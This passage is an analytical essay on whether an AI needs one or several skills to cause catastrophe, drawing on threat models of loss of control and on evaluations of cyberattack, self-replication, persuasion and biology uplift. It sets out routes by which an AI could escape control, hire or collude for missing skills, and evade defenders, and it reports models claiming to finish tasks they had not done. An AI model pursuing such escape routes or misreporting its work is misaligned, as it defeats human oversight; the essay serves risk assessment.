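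Aguirre would make developers strictly liable, that is, liable without proof of fault, for any harm done by a system that is strong in all three properties. Developers of systems that lacked one of them could claim a "safe harbor" and face only ordinary, fault-based liability. A self-driving car would qualify for the safe harbor because it is narrow, and a capable general system would qualify if it had little ability to act on its own.

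This is a weakest-link rule, but the same essay also contains the other two kinds of rule. Its proposed safety standards count how many of the three properties are strong and become stricter with each one, which is an additive rule that scores each property 0 or 1. In a footnote, Aguirre adds that an expert AI for virology should probably face more scrutiny than its count suggests, even if it is narrow and passive, so one skill is enough in that case. This exception fits Sienicki and Sienicki's point that misuse doesn't require much autonomy.

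In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) claim that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (the range of actions open to it) to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They compare a system without affordances to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world.

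They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. It would not pursue goals of its own, and its only actions would be its answers. Restricting either its goals or its actions should be enough in theory, but the team restricts both because agency comes in degrees and they want a margin for error.

Neither proposal shows that an AI needs several *skills* to be dangerous. Of the three properties on Bengio's list, only intelligence is a matter of skill. Someone could accept the whole list and still believe that superb hacking ability is enough intelligence to make a goal-directed system with internet access dangerous. Separately, Bengio and colleagues say that an AI without expert knowledge in areas such as persuasion and hacking couldn't escape human control by itself, even if it were superhuman in its own field. They also expect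 any plan for taking control of humanity to be complex and take a long time, which would make long-term planning a requirement.

People can also add a missing property from outside, so its absence protects them only as long as nobody does. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A fairly simple program could run this loop, and the program and the AI together would behave like an agent.

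### The case that one capability is enough

The contrary view is that any one of several things going wrong could lead to disaster. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala argues that an AI could acquire *crucial capabilities* for causing a catastrophe at any stage between today's narrow systems and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans in every field. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He argues that the AI would only need to excel in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for the harm. This is his reply to some critics, who say that it makes no sense to worry about an AI that is superhuman in general because intelligence has many dimensions.

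The level of skill at which an AI becomes dangerous depends on the world's defences. An AI would need less skill at biological warfare to pose a major risk if countries were slow to detect outbreaks and make vaccines, so the danger threshold can fall even if the AI stays the same.

The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Sotala includes events that kill ten million people or more, even if no AI ends up in charge. To kill that many people, an AI wouldn't need the skills to run the world afterwards, or even to survive the attack. Much of the disagreement about whether one capability is enough may come from people having different catastrophes in mind.

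Sotala applies the any-one rule to combinations of capabilities, though. He expects that many different combinations, including some that nobody has thought of, could be as dangerous as superintelligence. Each combination may need several skills.

The list in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) has the same structure. A *tripwire capability* is one that would require a developer to have strong safeguards in place, and to delay its AI if necessary. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. He proposes six tripwires, any one of which is enough to require safeguards. The last column of the table is an inference from his descriptions.

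| Tripwire | What the AI could do | What would have to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advise a non-expert as well as a human expert could | The wish to attack, money, materials and laboratory work |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Raise modest state programmes to the level of a top team | A state that wants such weapons |
| Cyber operations | Raise a modest state's remote hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | A hostile state and any work on site |
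| Finding software flaws | Find or exploit valuable new flaws far faster than people do now | The rest of the attack |
| Persuasion | Change many more minds per dollar than professional campaigns | A campaign and a way to reach people |
| AI research | Replace a leading company's research teams, or speed up progress dramatically | Computing power |

Most of these "single" capabilities combine several skills. An AI that guides a novice through making a weapon has to know the science, recognise what went wrong from a photograph or description, and explain how to fix it. The cyber operations tripwire covers everything from finding flaws to conducting coordinated operations.

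Finding software flaws comes closest to being a single skill, and Karnofsky doubts that it clearly poses a major risk alone. Software companies might use the same ability to find and fix the flaws first, and a damaging attack takes much more than a flaw and a way to exploit it. But he thinks a large enough number of valuable flaws might overwhelm the defenders. His example is NotPetya, a 2017 attack that relied largely on two exploits and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. If attacks like that became common, extreme strength in one skill might make up for ordinary ability in the rest, as the additive rule predicts.

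Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and says more analysis could remove some tripwires or add others. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties might matter most where he weighs damage against the cost of safeguards.

### What is a skill worth without access?

An AI's skills can do damage only if the AI, or someone using it, can act. An AI that is brilliant at hacking but runs on a disconnected computer has few opportunities to hack anything, though it can still influence the people who read its output. Bengio and colleagues add that restricting an AI to the internet is a much weaker limit than it sounds, since the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

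Access can also make up for a lack of skill. As Sotala points out, a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal. An AI with modest abilities and control of such an arsenal would be more dangerous than a highly intelligent one cut off from the outside world.

An AI might not need any special skill to get access, because people might grant it. Sotala suggests they might do so to keep up with competitors, for criminal purposes, out of moral conviction, because they trust the AI, or because they are desperate, for example if they are close to death. An AI could also officially only advise a company, while the staff follow all its advice because it has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

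The role of access weakens both sides of the debate. If access is necessary, no skill is sufficient by itself, so the rule that one capability is enough can hold only for systems that already have access or whose users supply it. But if people hand over access freely, an AI no longer needs some skills that look essential, such as breaking out of a secure computer. So whether a particular AI is dangerous depends partly on how people deploy it, which a list of its skill levels leaves out.

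### Can an AI buy or borrow a missing skill?

An AI that can't do something might get someone else to do it. Bengio and colleagues imagine an AI that breaks into cryptocurrency wallets and uses the money to influence people, or one that pays individuals and companies to carry out tasks. They also worry that narrow AI agents with complementary skills might collude.

Under the weakest-link rule, a human helper makes up for a missing capability in the same way as a second AI system with different strengths. For example, an AI that is good at planning and hacking but can't do laboratory work could hire a technician.

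An AI also needs some skill to get help. It has to find money, explain the task, judge whether the helper did it properly and avoid raising suspicion. A system that is very bad at dealing with people can't easily use people to fix that weakness. Buying or borrowing abilities can therefore remove some requirements, but the AI still needs a few basic abilities of its own.

Getting help also risks discovery. Bengio and colleagues note that some people are hard to persuade, so trying to recruit them could reveal part of the plan. If each of 20 helpers has an independent 5% chance of reporting the AI, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The AI could lower this risk by building trust first or by giving each helper a task that looks harmless. An AI that relies on outside help to cover a gap is still weaker than one that has the skill itself, particularly if the plan must stay secret for years.

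### Can it learn the missing skill?

An AI that is good enough at AI research might be able to create whatever skills it lacks. This *generator argument* is the strongest reason to think that one particular capability is enough for catastrophic danger. It goes back at least to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter on these superpowers, an AI with strong AI research skills might be able to build its own social skills.

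One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* thought other superpowers might work as generators too. An AI with extraordinary powers of manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it. One that was very good at hacking or making money could pay for the research, if its social skills were about as good as a person's.

Karnofsky estimates that the top teams working on frontier AI have no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. An AI that could do their work might be equivalent to hundreds of thousands of extra researchers, because a developer could run so many copies. He thinks the resulting progress could lead to AI that is vastly better than humans at hacking, persuasion and weapons development. Crossing his tripwire for AI research could therefore lead to crossing most of his others.

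If this is right, the weakest-link rule may describe an AI accurately today and still offer little reassurance. Suppose its planning is at 2, danger begins at 6, and planning normally improves by one point a year. The gap would close in four years, or in 16 months if automated research tripled the pace. The generator argument is then a claim about how long a gap lasts. On these numbers, developers who are watching would still have time to react, but with a much larger speed-up they might not.

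AI research is also a poor example of a single skill. Karnofsky suggests that being good at it could indicate general abilities in problem-solving, troubleshooting and coordination. An AI that could do all the work of a leading research team might have few serious gaps in its abilities. A narrower system, good at running experiments but poor at choosing them, would have more gaps and be less able to close them.

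Such an AI would also need computing power, data, time and some way of telling whether a new version was better. Toner's point about tasks without a clear signal of success applies here, since the missing skills might be the ones that are hardest to train. Unless the AI could train a new version in secret, its developers could test that version before giving it any access. The generator argument is much stronger if the AI can take over computers outside its developers' control, but the AI then needs hacking skill as well as research skill.

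The improved version would often be a different system, so an AI with harmful goals would also have to make sure that its successor shared them. Bengio and colleagues think an AI and its improved versions would be likely to collude if they were built in a way that gave them the same goals, but it is unclear how often they would be built that way.

If the last dangerous skill arrives long after the others, developers get longer to study the earlier ones, but those skills also keep improving. Once the AI has the full set, it is stronger than it would have been if all the skills had arrived together.

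For people who want AI to help with alignment, the generator argument is the most important argument for the any-one rule. Alignment research involves much of the same work as other AI research, such as writing code and running experiments on models. If skill at this work is dangerous by itself, being weak at persuasion or hacking doesn't make a useful system manageable. A developer could still try to manage it by controlling how much computing power it has and what it may train. Safety would then depend on access and oversight rather than on a gap in the system's skills.

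### Several routes, each needing several skills

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Sotala expects dangerous combinations, most of Karnofsky's tripwires are bundles of skills, and Bengio and colleagues accept that there are several ways to lose control of AI. A rule that fits all of them is that any of several routes leads to catastrophe, and each route needs several skills. To apply it, take the lowest skill on each route and then the highest of these results:

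danger = max over routes (min over the skills that the route needs)

In the terms of *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, each route is conjunctive and the set of routes is disjunctive. The formula reduces to the weakest-link rule if there is only one route, and to the any-one rule if every route needs just one skill.

One example has five skills, three routes to catastrophe, and a danger threshold of 6. People could carry out a mass-casualty attack with an AI that is good at biology and teaching. An AI could escape human control by combining planning with either hacking or persuasion.

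| | Biology | Teaching | Planning | Hacking | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| System E | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| System F | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

| | Attack by people | Escape by hacking | Escape by persuasion | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| System E | 3 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| System F | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Systems D and E are dangerous, each for a different reason, and F isn't, although it has three skills at 9. When applied to all five skills, each of the simple rules misclassifies at least one of these systems. Under the weakest-link rule, none of them is dangerous, because each has a skill at 2 or 3, while under the any-one rule all three are. The average gets all three wrong, with D at 5.2, E at 5 and F at 6.6.

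Whether F is dangerous depends on who uses it. A trained biologist who can correct their own mistakes doesn't need a good teacher, so F's skill in biology is enough. A criminal gang could plan a cyberattack and leave the hacking to F. Each skill that people bring is one the AI doesn't have to supply, so with enough help, a route to catastrophe that requires several skills can be completed with only one from the AI.

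This is why the answer differs between harms. In a mass-casualty attack, people supply the intention, the money and the physical work. Karnofsky points out that few people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and that few of those would want to use one. Expertise is therefore what many possible attackers are missing, and an AI that provides it could be enough even if it couldn't plan simple everyday tasks. Something close to the any-one rule is plausible for this harm, provided that "one" means a practical ability to advise people and not just knowledge of biology. Better control of materials would raise the threshold, as Karnofsky says of restrictions on DNA synthesis.

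An AI acting against everybody, including its developers, has to supply or obtain nearly everything it needs itself. It has to hide its intentions, carry a plan through setbacks and get resources that people would rather not give it. Bengio and colleagues sketch three stages, in which the AI plans and gathers resources, then gains influence through manipulation, bribery or hacking, and finally disempowers humanity, for instance with engineered pathogens. Poor hacking may not matter if the AI is good at persuasion, because either can serve the second stage. But it is hard to see how an AI could skip the first stage. The weakest-link rule is therefore much more plausible for this harm, at least for planning and deception.

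Having several routes helps an AI less if they share a step. With five independent routes, each made up of three steps with a 50% chance of success each, the chance that at least one route works is 49%. If all five share a planning step, the chance falls to 38%, because a planning failure blocks them all. If the AI can't plan at all, the chance is zero, however many routes there are.

A gap makes a system manageable if every route to catastrophe requires the missing skill and neither people nor other systems will supply it. In the example, weak hacking blocks only one of the two ways of escaping control. Weak planning blocks both, but it doesn't stop the attack by people. When two experts disagree about whether a gap is reassuring, it would help to ask each for a route that avoids it.

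If people can't think of a way for an AI to cause a catastrophe without a particular skill, that is weak evidence that no such way exists. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to playing against a superhuman chess program, where a person can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. The argument that an AI is safe because it lacks a skill is therefore most convincing when there is a general reason why any plan would need that skill, as there may be for long-term planning. It is much less convincing for a skill like hacking, which matters mainly on the routes people have already imagined.

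## What have tests shown about systems that have some dangerous skills and lack others?

Tests can help answer some questions that arguments about imagined plans leave open. Researchers can't test a catastrophe directly, so they score an AI on separate skills, have it attempt a long chain of steps, or give it to people and count how many finish a difficult task. Newer models have already overtaken most of those tested, but the results are still evidence about how skills combine.

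### Partial progress through a simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

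Opus 4.6 would get credit for half an attack under an additive score. That much progress is of little use to an attacker who wants control of the whole network, but it may be enough for one who only wants something that can be reached before then.

Mythos Preview did much better on single skills than on full attacks. It solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test skills in isolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that it also solved all six of the longest single tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows a similar gap. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it scored 71.4% on expert tasks but finished only 2 attacks in 10.

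Mythos Preview finished the chain in 3 of 10 attempts, so it had every skill the chain required. It failed the other seven times because it didn't apply those skills consistently. If each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, a 30% completion rate would correspond to about 96% reliability per step. In May, a newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts, which corresponds to about 98%. On that assumption, two more percentage points of reliability per step would be enough to double the completion rate, but with only ten attempts each, the two versions might be equally good.

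Having a skill but using it inconsistently reduces the danger much less than lacking it does, at least while an attacker can keep trying. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt had no consequences for the model.

Chained tests also don't measure a model's skill at any steps after the one where it fails. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack, this one on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. In May, the newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

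It is also hard to tell from a stall which skill is missing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with models anyone can download. One downloadable model, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on single tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On the multi-step test The Last Ones, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI says it can't tell from its data whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it can't keep a long plan going.

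### A harder network, and a skill that the tests leave out

The newest result looks like a sudden jump. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, broke into Zero Energy, a much better protected simulated network, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had done best on The Last Ones in an earlier round, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

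Under Kremer's model, we would expect a system to jump from no successes to constant success when it closes its last skill gap. But a moderate improvement in every skill could produce the same jump on a long task graded only as pass or fail.

AISI planted the chain of weaknesses in the network The Last Ones, so the steps are necessary by design, and failures there can't show that skills combine by the weakest-link rule in general. The network Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model can look for a path that suits its strengths. This is closer to a world with several routes to a catastrophe, each needing several skills. A mistake in Zero Energy's setup let the models bypass an early stage, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

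Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for three separate skill areas and for attacks with several stages. Irregular is a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, and it worked with OpenAI on this evaluation.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
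| Attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |

Success on the long attacks more than doubled while evasion, which presumably means getting past defences unnoticed, hardly changed. If a strict weakest-link rule held and evasion was the weakest required skill, improving the other two would not have raised success. So either these attacks need little evasion, or strength in other skills made up for weak evasion. The percentages come from different sets of tasks, so the skill with the lowest score may not be the weakest.

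Evasion probably matters more in a real company, where security staff respond to alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Without active defenders, the test did not require the model to evade them, which may be the skill at which GPT-6 Astra is weakest.

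### Self-replication, scored one skill at a time

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the abilities an AI would need to copy itself to other computers and run there. It lists four: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there while avoiding human control. AISI divided these into 20 groups of tasks and tried seven models on them. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but on only 9 with the hardest versions of the tasks.

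These scores are generous, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each one has about a 50% chance of passing. An AI that has to get through the whole sequence unnoticed might not get ten attempts at each stage.

If a model can't do one of the component tasks, AISI infers that it probably can't self-replicate. AISI doesn't make the reverse inference, because a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could self-replicate. RepliBench scores the components separately, so it can't confirm that every component is necessary. That claim comes from AISI's analysis of the problem.

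Every model failed to get past a simulated identity check like those banks use. AISI concluded that models would have great difficulty using the traditional financial system "without human enablers". But a missing skill can be fragile protection, because one willing person could remove this obstacle, and AISI expected better image generation to improve the scores soon. The failure is also weak evidence about whether models could get money in other ways.

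The scores could also be too low because some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on, and others skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. Errors like these matter most under the weakest-link rule, where an argument that a system is safe because of one gap depends on measuring that gap accurately. If a system scores 8, 8, 8 and 2 but the 2 should have been an 8, correcting the error raises its average only from 6.5 to 8, but raises its minimum from 2 to 8.

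AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running.

### Persuasion beyond human experts

Testing the any-one rule requires a different kind of evidence, from a system with one extremely strong skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of such a skill. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, in which a participant chatted by text with either a human or an AI. The first three experiments measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far the conversation moved the participant's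 opinion on a political question.

The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash bonuses. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No individual human did better than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

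The AI in the charity experiment was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier experiments. On average, it got only halfway through The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 therefore has a jagged profile, since it is better than expert humans at one potentially dangerous skill but unable to complete an attack that needs many steps. If persuasion alone were enough for a catastrophe, and the danger threshold were the level of human experts, Opus 4.6 would already be over it. It has been available since February 2026 without causing a catastrophe, so at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong.

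The experiments can't show which one. Beating every human expert by a few points may still fall far short of a danger threshold. The effects also faded. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues haven't tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

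The researchers also recruited the audience and paid people to take part in the conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. A real persuader has to reach people and hold their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online platforms control who can contact whom. The study measured persuasion with an audience already provided, so its results fit Karnofsky's view that a persuasive AI would still need a campaign around it.

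The AI normally replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. So a developer might reduce this particular danger by limiting the length and speed of messages, without changing the model. The limit would not affect someone who ran their own copy.

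### Novices in a biology laboratory

Unlike the previous tests, which measured what AI does by itself, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what people can do with it. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instructors on five tasks that model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks.

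Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). An analysis the team hadn't planned in advance combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit.

These results could be a weakest-link pattern. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. The exception was the final completion of one core task, molecular cloning. The conversation records suggest this was because the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for cloning they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but chose the correct ones about equally often. If AI helps with everything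 except the hardest part, people get further but no more of them finish.

These results could be due to noise. The two groups differ by one finisher, and Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people carry an early lead from one step to the next.

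If AI had made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, about 2.7 times as many people would have finished all three, or about 14 of the 77. But the tasks weren't independent, since an able participant tends to do well on several. The team's statistical model allows for this and puts the gain for the core sequence at 1.32, or about seven finishers. Four people finished, and the difference could easily be chance. The completion figures are therefore very weak evidence about the rule, and the main evidence for a weak link is the records on cloning.

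Other findings give some support to the idea that practical laboratory work was a weak link too. AISI reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan, compared with people with only the internet. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. But AISI says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship between AI use and success on the cell-growing task. These results all come from models released before the end of 2025, so they are a poor guide to how much help current models give.

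### How people fill an AI's gaps

People and tools can fill an AI's gaps, as a human helper would for the identity check. Like two AI systems with different strengths, a person and an AI together have roughly the higher of their two levels on each step. If the task needs every step, this gives:

team's result = min over steps (max(person's level, AI's level))

Suppose a task has three steps, and an AI is excellent at the first two and very poor at the third, with skill levels of (9, 9, 1). An expert has levels of (8, 3, 8) and a novice has (2, 2, 2).

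| | Levels on the three steps | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | (9, 9, 1) | 1 | 6.3 |
| Expert alone | (8, 3, 8) | 3 | 6.3 |
| Expert with AI | (9, 9, 8) | 8 | 8.7 |
| Novice alone | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Novice with AI | (9, 9, 2) | 2 | 6.7 |

The AI raises the expert from 3 to 8 because it is strong where the expert is weak. It leaves the novice at 2 because neither the novice nor the AI can do the last step. If the result were an average, the novice would gain about twice as much as the expert, so who becomes more dangerous with the AI's help depends on the rule. A trial with only novices can therefore show almost no benefit from an AI that greatly helps a trained person.

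Progress in AI can reverse this pattern. If the AI's level on the last step rises from 1 to 6, the novice's result rises from 2 to 6, while the expert's stays at 8. Raising the AI's level on its two strong steps from 9 to 10 helps neither. To see how much a new model adds to the danger from novices, an evaluator should look at the steps where the old model and the novices were both weak.

The formula assumes that the team knows whom to trust on each step. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise an AI's mistakes and ask better questions, while novices may not know enough to do either, though they didn't test this. A novice who follows the AI's bad advice on the last step would drop from 2 to 1 and do worse than without the AI. The formula can also underestimate the team, because an AI might teach a novice to do the last step, or an expert's guidance might improve the AI's work.

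How easily a person can fill a gap in a model's skills depends on the kind of gap. If GLM-5.2 stalls on The Last Ones because one step is too hard, someone who can do that step might get it moving again in an hour. If it stalls because it can't keep a long plan going, the person has to direct it throughout, which takes far more time and skill. So a stall could be a serious or a minor obstacle to an attacker, and tests of models working alone can't show which. AISI acknowledges that human guidance might have improved its results on Zero Energy, and it didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes.

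## Does useful research need every skill, or can strong skills make up for weak ones?

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who writes the blog Experimental History, calls science a "strong-link problem", meaning that how well it does depends on its best work and bad work hardly matters. Music is similar, because people play the songs they like and ignore the rest. Food safety is a weak-link problem, because one contaminated meal can kill. Mastroianni points out that over time people kept the theories that explained the world better and dropped bad ideas, such as judging character by the bumps on a person's head. He concludes that peer review, which takes about 15,000 years of effort every year, is the wrong tool, because a filter against the worst research also removes some of the best.

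This applies the any-one rule to research results instead of skills. If the rule holds for alignment research, an AI that writes a thousand worthless papers and one brilliant one is extremely useful.

But Mastroianni's claim is about the long run. He accepts that bad ideas waste resources, that frauds mislead people for a while, and that it can take longer than a human lifetime to find out which ideas are better. Alignment researchers may have much less time. A developer deciding whether to train a more powerful system has to rely on the evidence available at the time. That decision is closer to a weakest-link problem, like food safety, than to a strong-link problem, like music, because a false conclusion that the system is safe could do harm that no good result elsewhere would undo.

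A commenter on the post thinks science is partly an "average-level problem". People use research to answer many small practical questions, such as which drug to prescribe, so it matters that most studies are reasonably good. This is close to the additive rule. Each of the three rules therefore fits some use of research.

Even where only the best results matter, somebody has to recognise them. Suppose an AI produces 100 findings, of which 5 are correct, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. On average the reviewer accepts 4.5 correct findings and 9.5 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the accepted findings are wrong. Producing ten times as many findings at the same accuracy doesn't change that proportion. If the reviewer accepts only 1% of the wrong findings, about 83% of the accepted ones are correct. Weak checking can therefore limit progress in a field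 that otherwise depends on its best work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites studies with a similar pattern in drug development, where AI speeds up discovery most in companies that know the field well enough to filter out false positives.

### Results in a field and skills in a project

A research project needs someone to choose a question, design an experiment, write the code and interpret the output. A team that can't interpret its data gets no result, however good its code is, so each project depends on its weakest skill. A field combines results from many projects and may depend on its best one. In the formula for routes to catastrophe, the highest of several minimums likewise determines the outcome.

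Running more projects doesn't help if they all lack the same skill. Tadepalli criticises the standard economic model of research on these grounds. In that model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and treats the tasks of AI research as complements instead.

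Within a single task, though, Tadepalli lets quality and quantity replace each other freely. An AI that does a task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately at low cost. Whether strong skills can make up for weak ones therefore depends on how finely an analyst divides the work. A great deal of cheap, mediocre code can make up for poor quality if coding is one task, but not if writing code and finding errors in it are separate tasks.

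### How much can one fast step speed up a project?

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, says how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work. If AI makes that work instant, the other 20 days remain, so the project is at most five times as fast. If AI does its part only ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. An AI that is ten times as fast but covers 90% of the work finishes in 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. Covering another tenth of the work is worth more here than becoming infinitely fast at the first 80%.

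The law is a special case of the common formula for combining skills, with speeds as the levels, shares of the original working time as the weights, and r = −1. This gives an elasticity of 0.5, which is why the law has a ceiling.

The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same steps in the same amounts. They could do better than it predicts by changing how they work. If writing code takes no time, for example, a team might run a hundred cheap simulations to choose one expensive experiment. They could also do worse, because checking AI's output adds work.

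*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applies the law to handing safety work over to AI. It argues against waiting for a more capable AI just because it would work faster, since people would need at least a few months to make the handover safe in any case. If they need four months, and the AI then does work that would take people 20 months, the whole process takes five months with an AI that is 20 times as fast as people and just over four with one that is 500 times as fast.

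### Weak links in economics

Economists ask the same question about whole economies. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks "weak links" if the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. This definition is broader than the strict weakest-link rule. In their model, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if output on most tasks is infinite.

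They calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs, and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to cognitive work worth a third of the American economy. The last column of the table applies it to 80% of the work, as in the 100-day project.

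| Elasticity between tasks | A third becomes infinitely productive | 80% becomes infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 times the output | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.61 | 1.9 times | 12 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 125 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law. Small differences in elasticity matter a great deal when AI does most of the work. Moving from 0.3 to 0.75 changes the result by a factor of about three in the middle column and over sixty in the last.

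Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. They base it on estimates of how easily machines replace workers, which are almost always below one, and argue that tasks are even harder to substitute for one another. They note that the share of American income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below one predicts this fall, because the price of an increasingly plentiful input drops faster than its quantity grows.

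This evidence comes from the whole economy, and research may be different. Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 for AI research also comes from a model of economic growth, and he tries values from 0 to 0.83. Bazzichi and colleagues assume an elasticity of exactly one for research and development tasks, which removes the ceiling. Researchers have mostly assumed the elasticity for research, not measured it. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the AI industry's large ones is due to how seriously economists take weak links.

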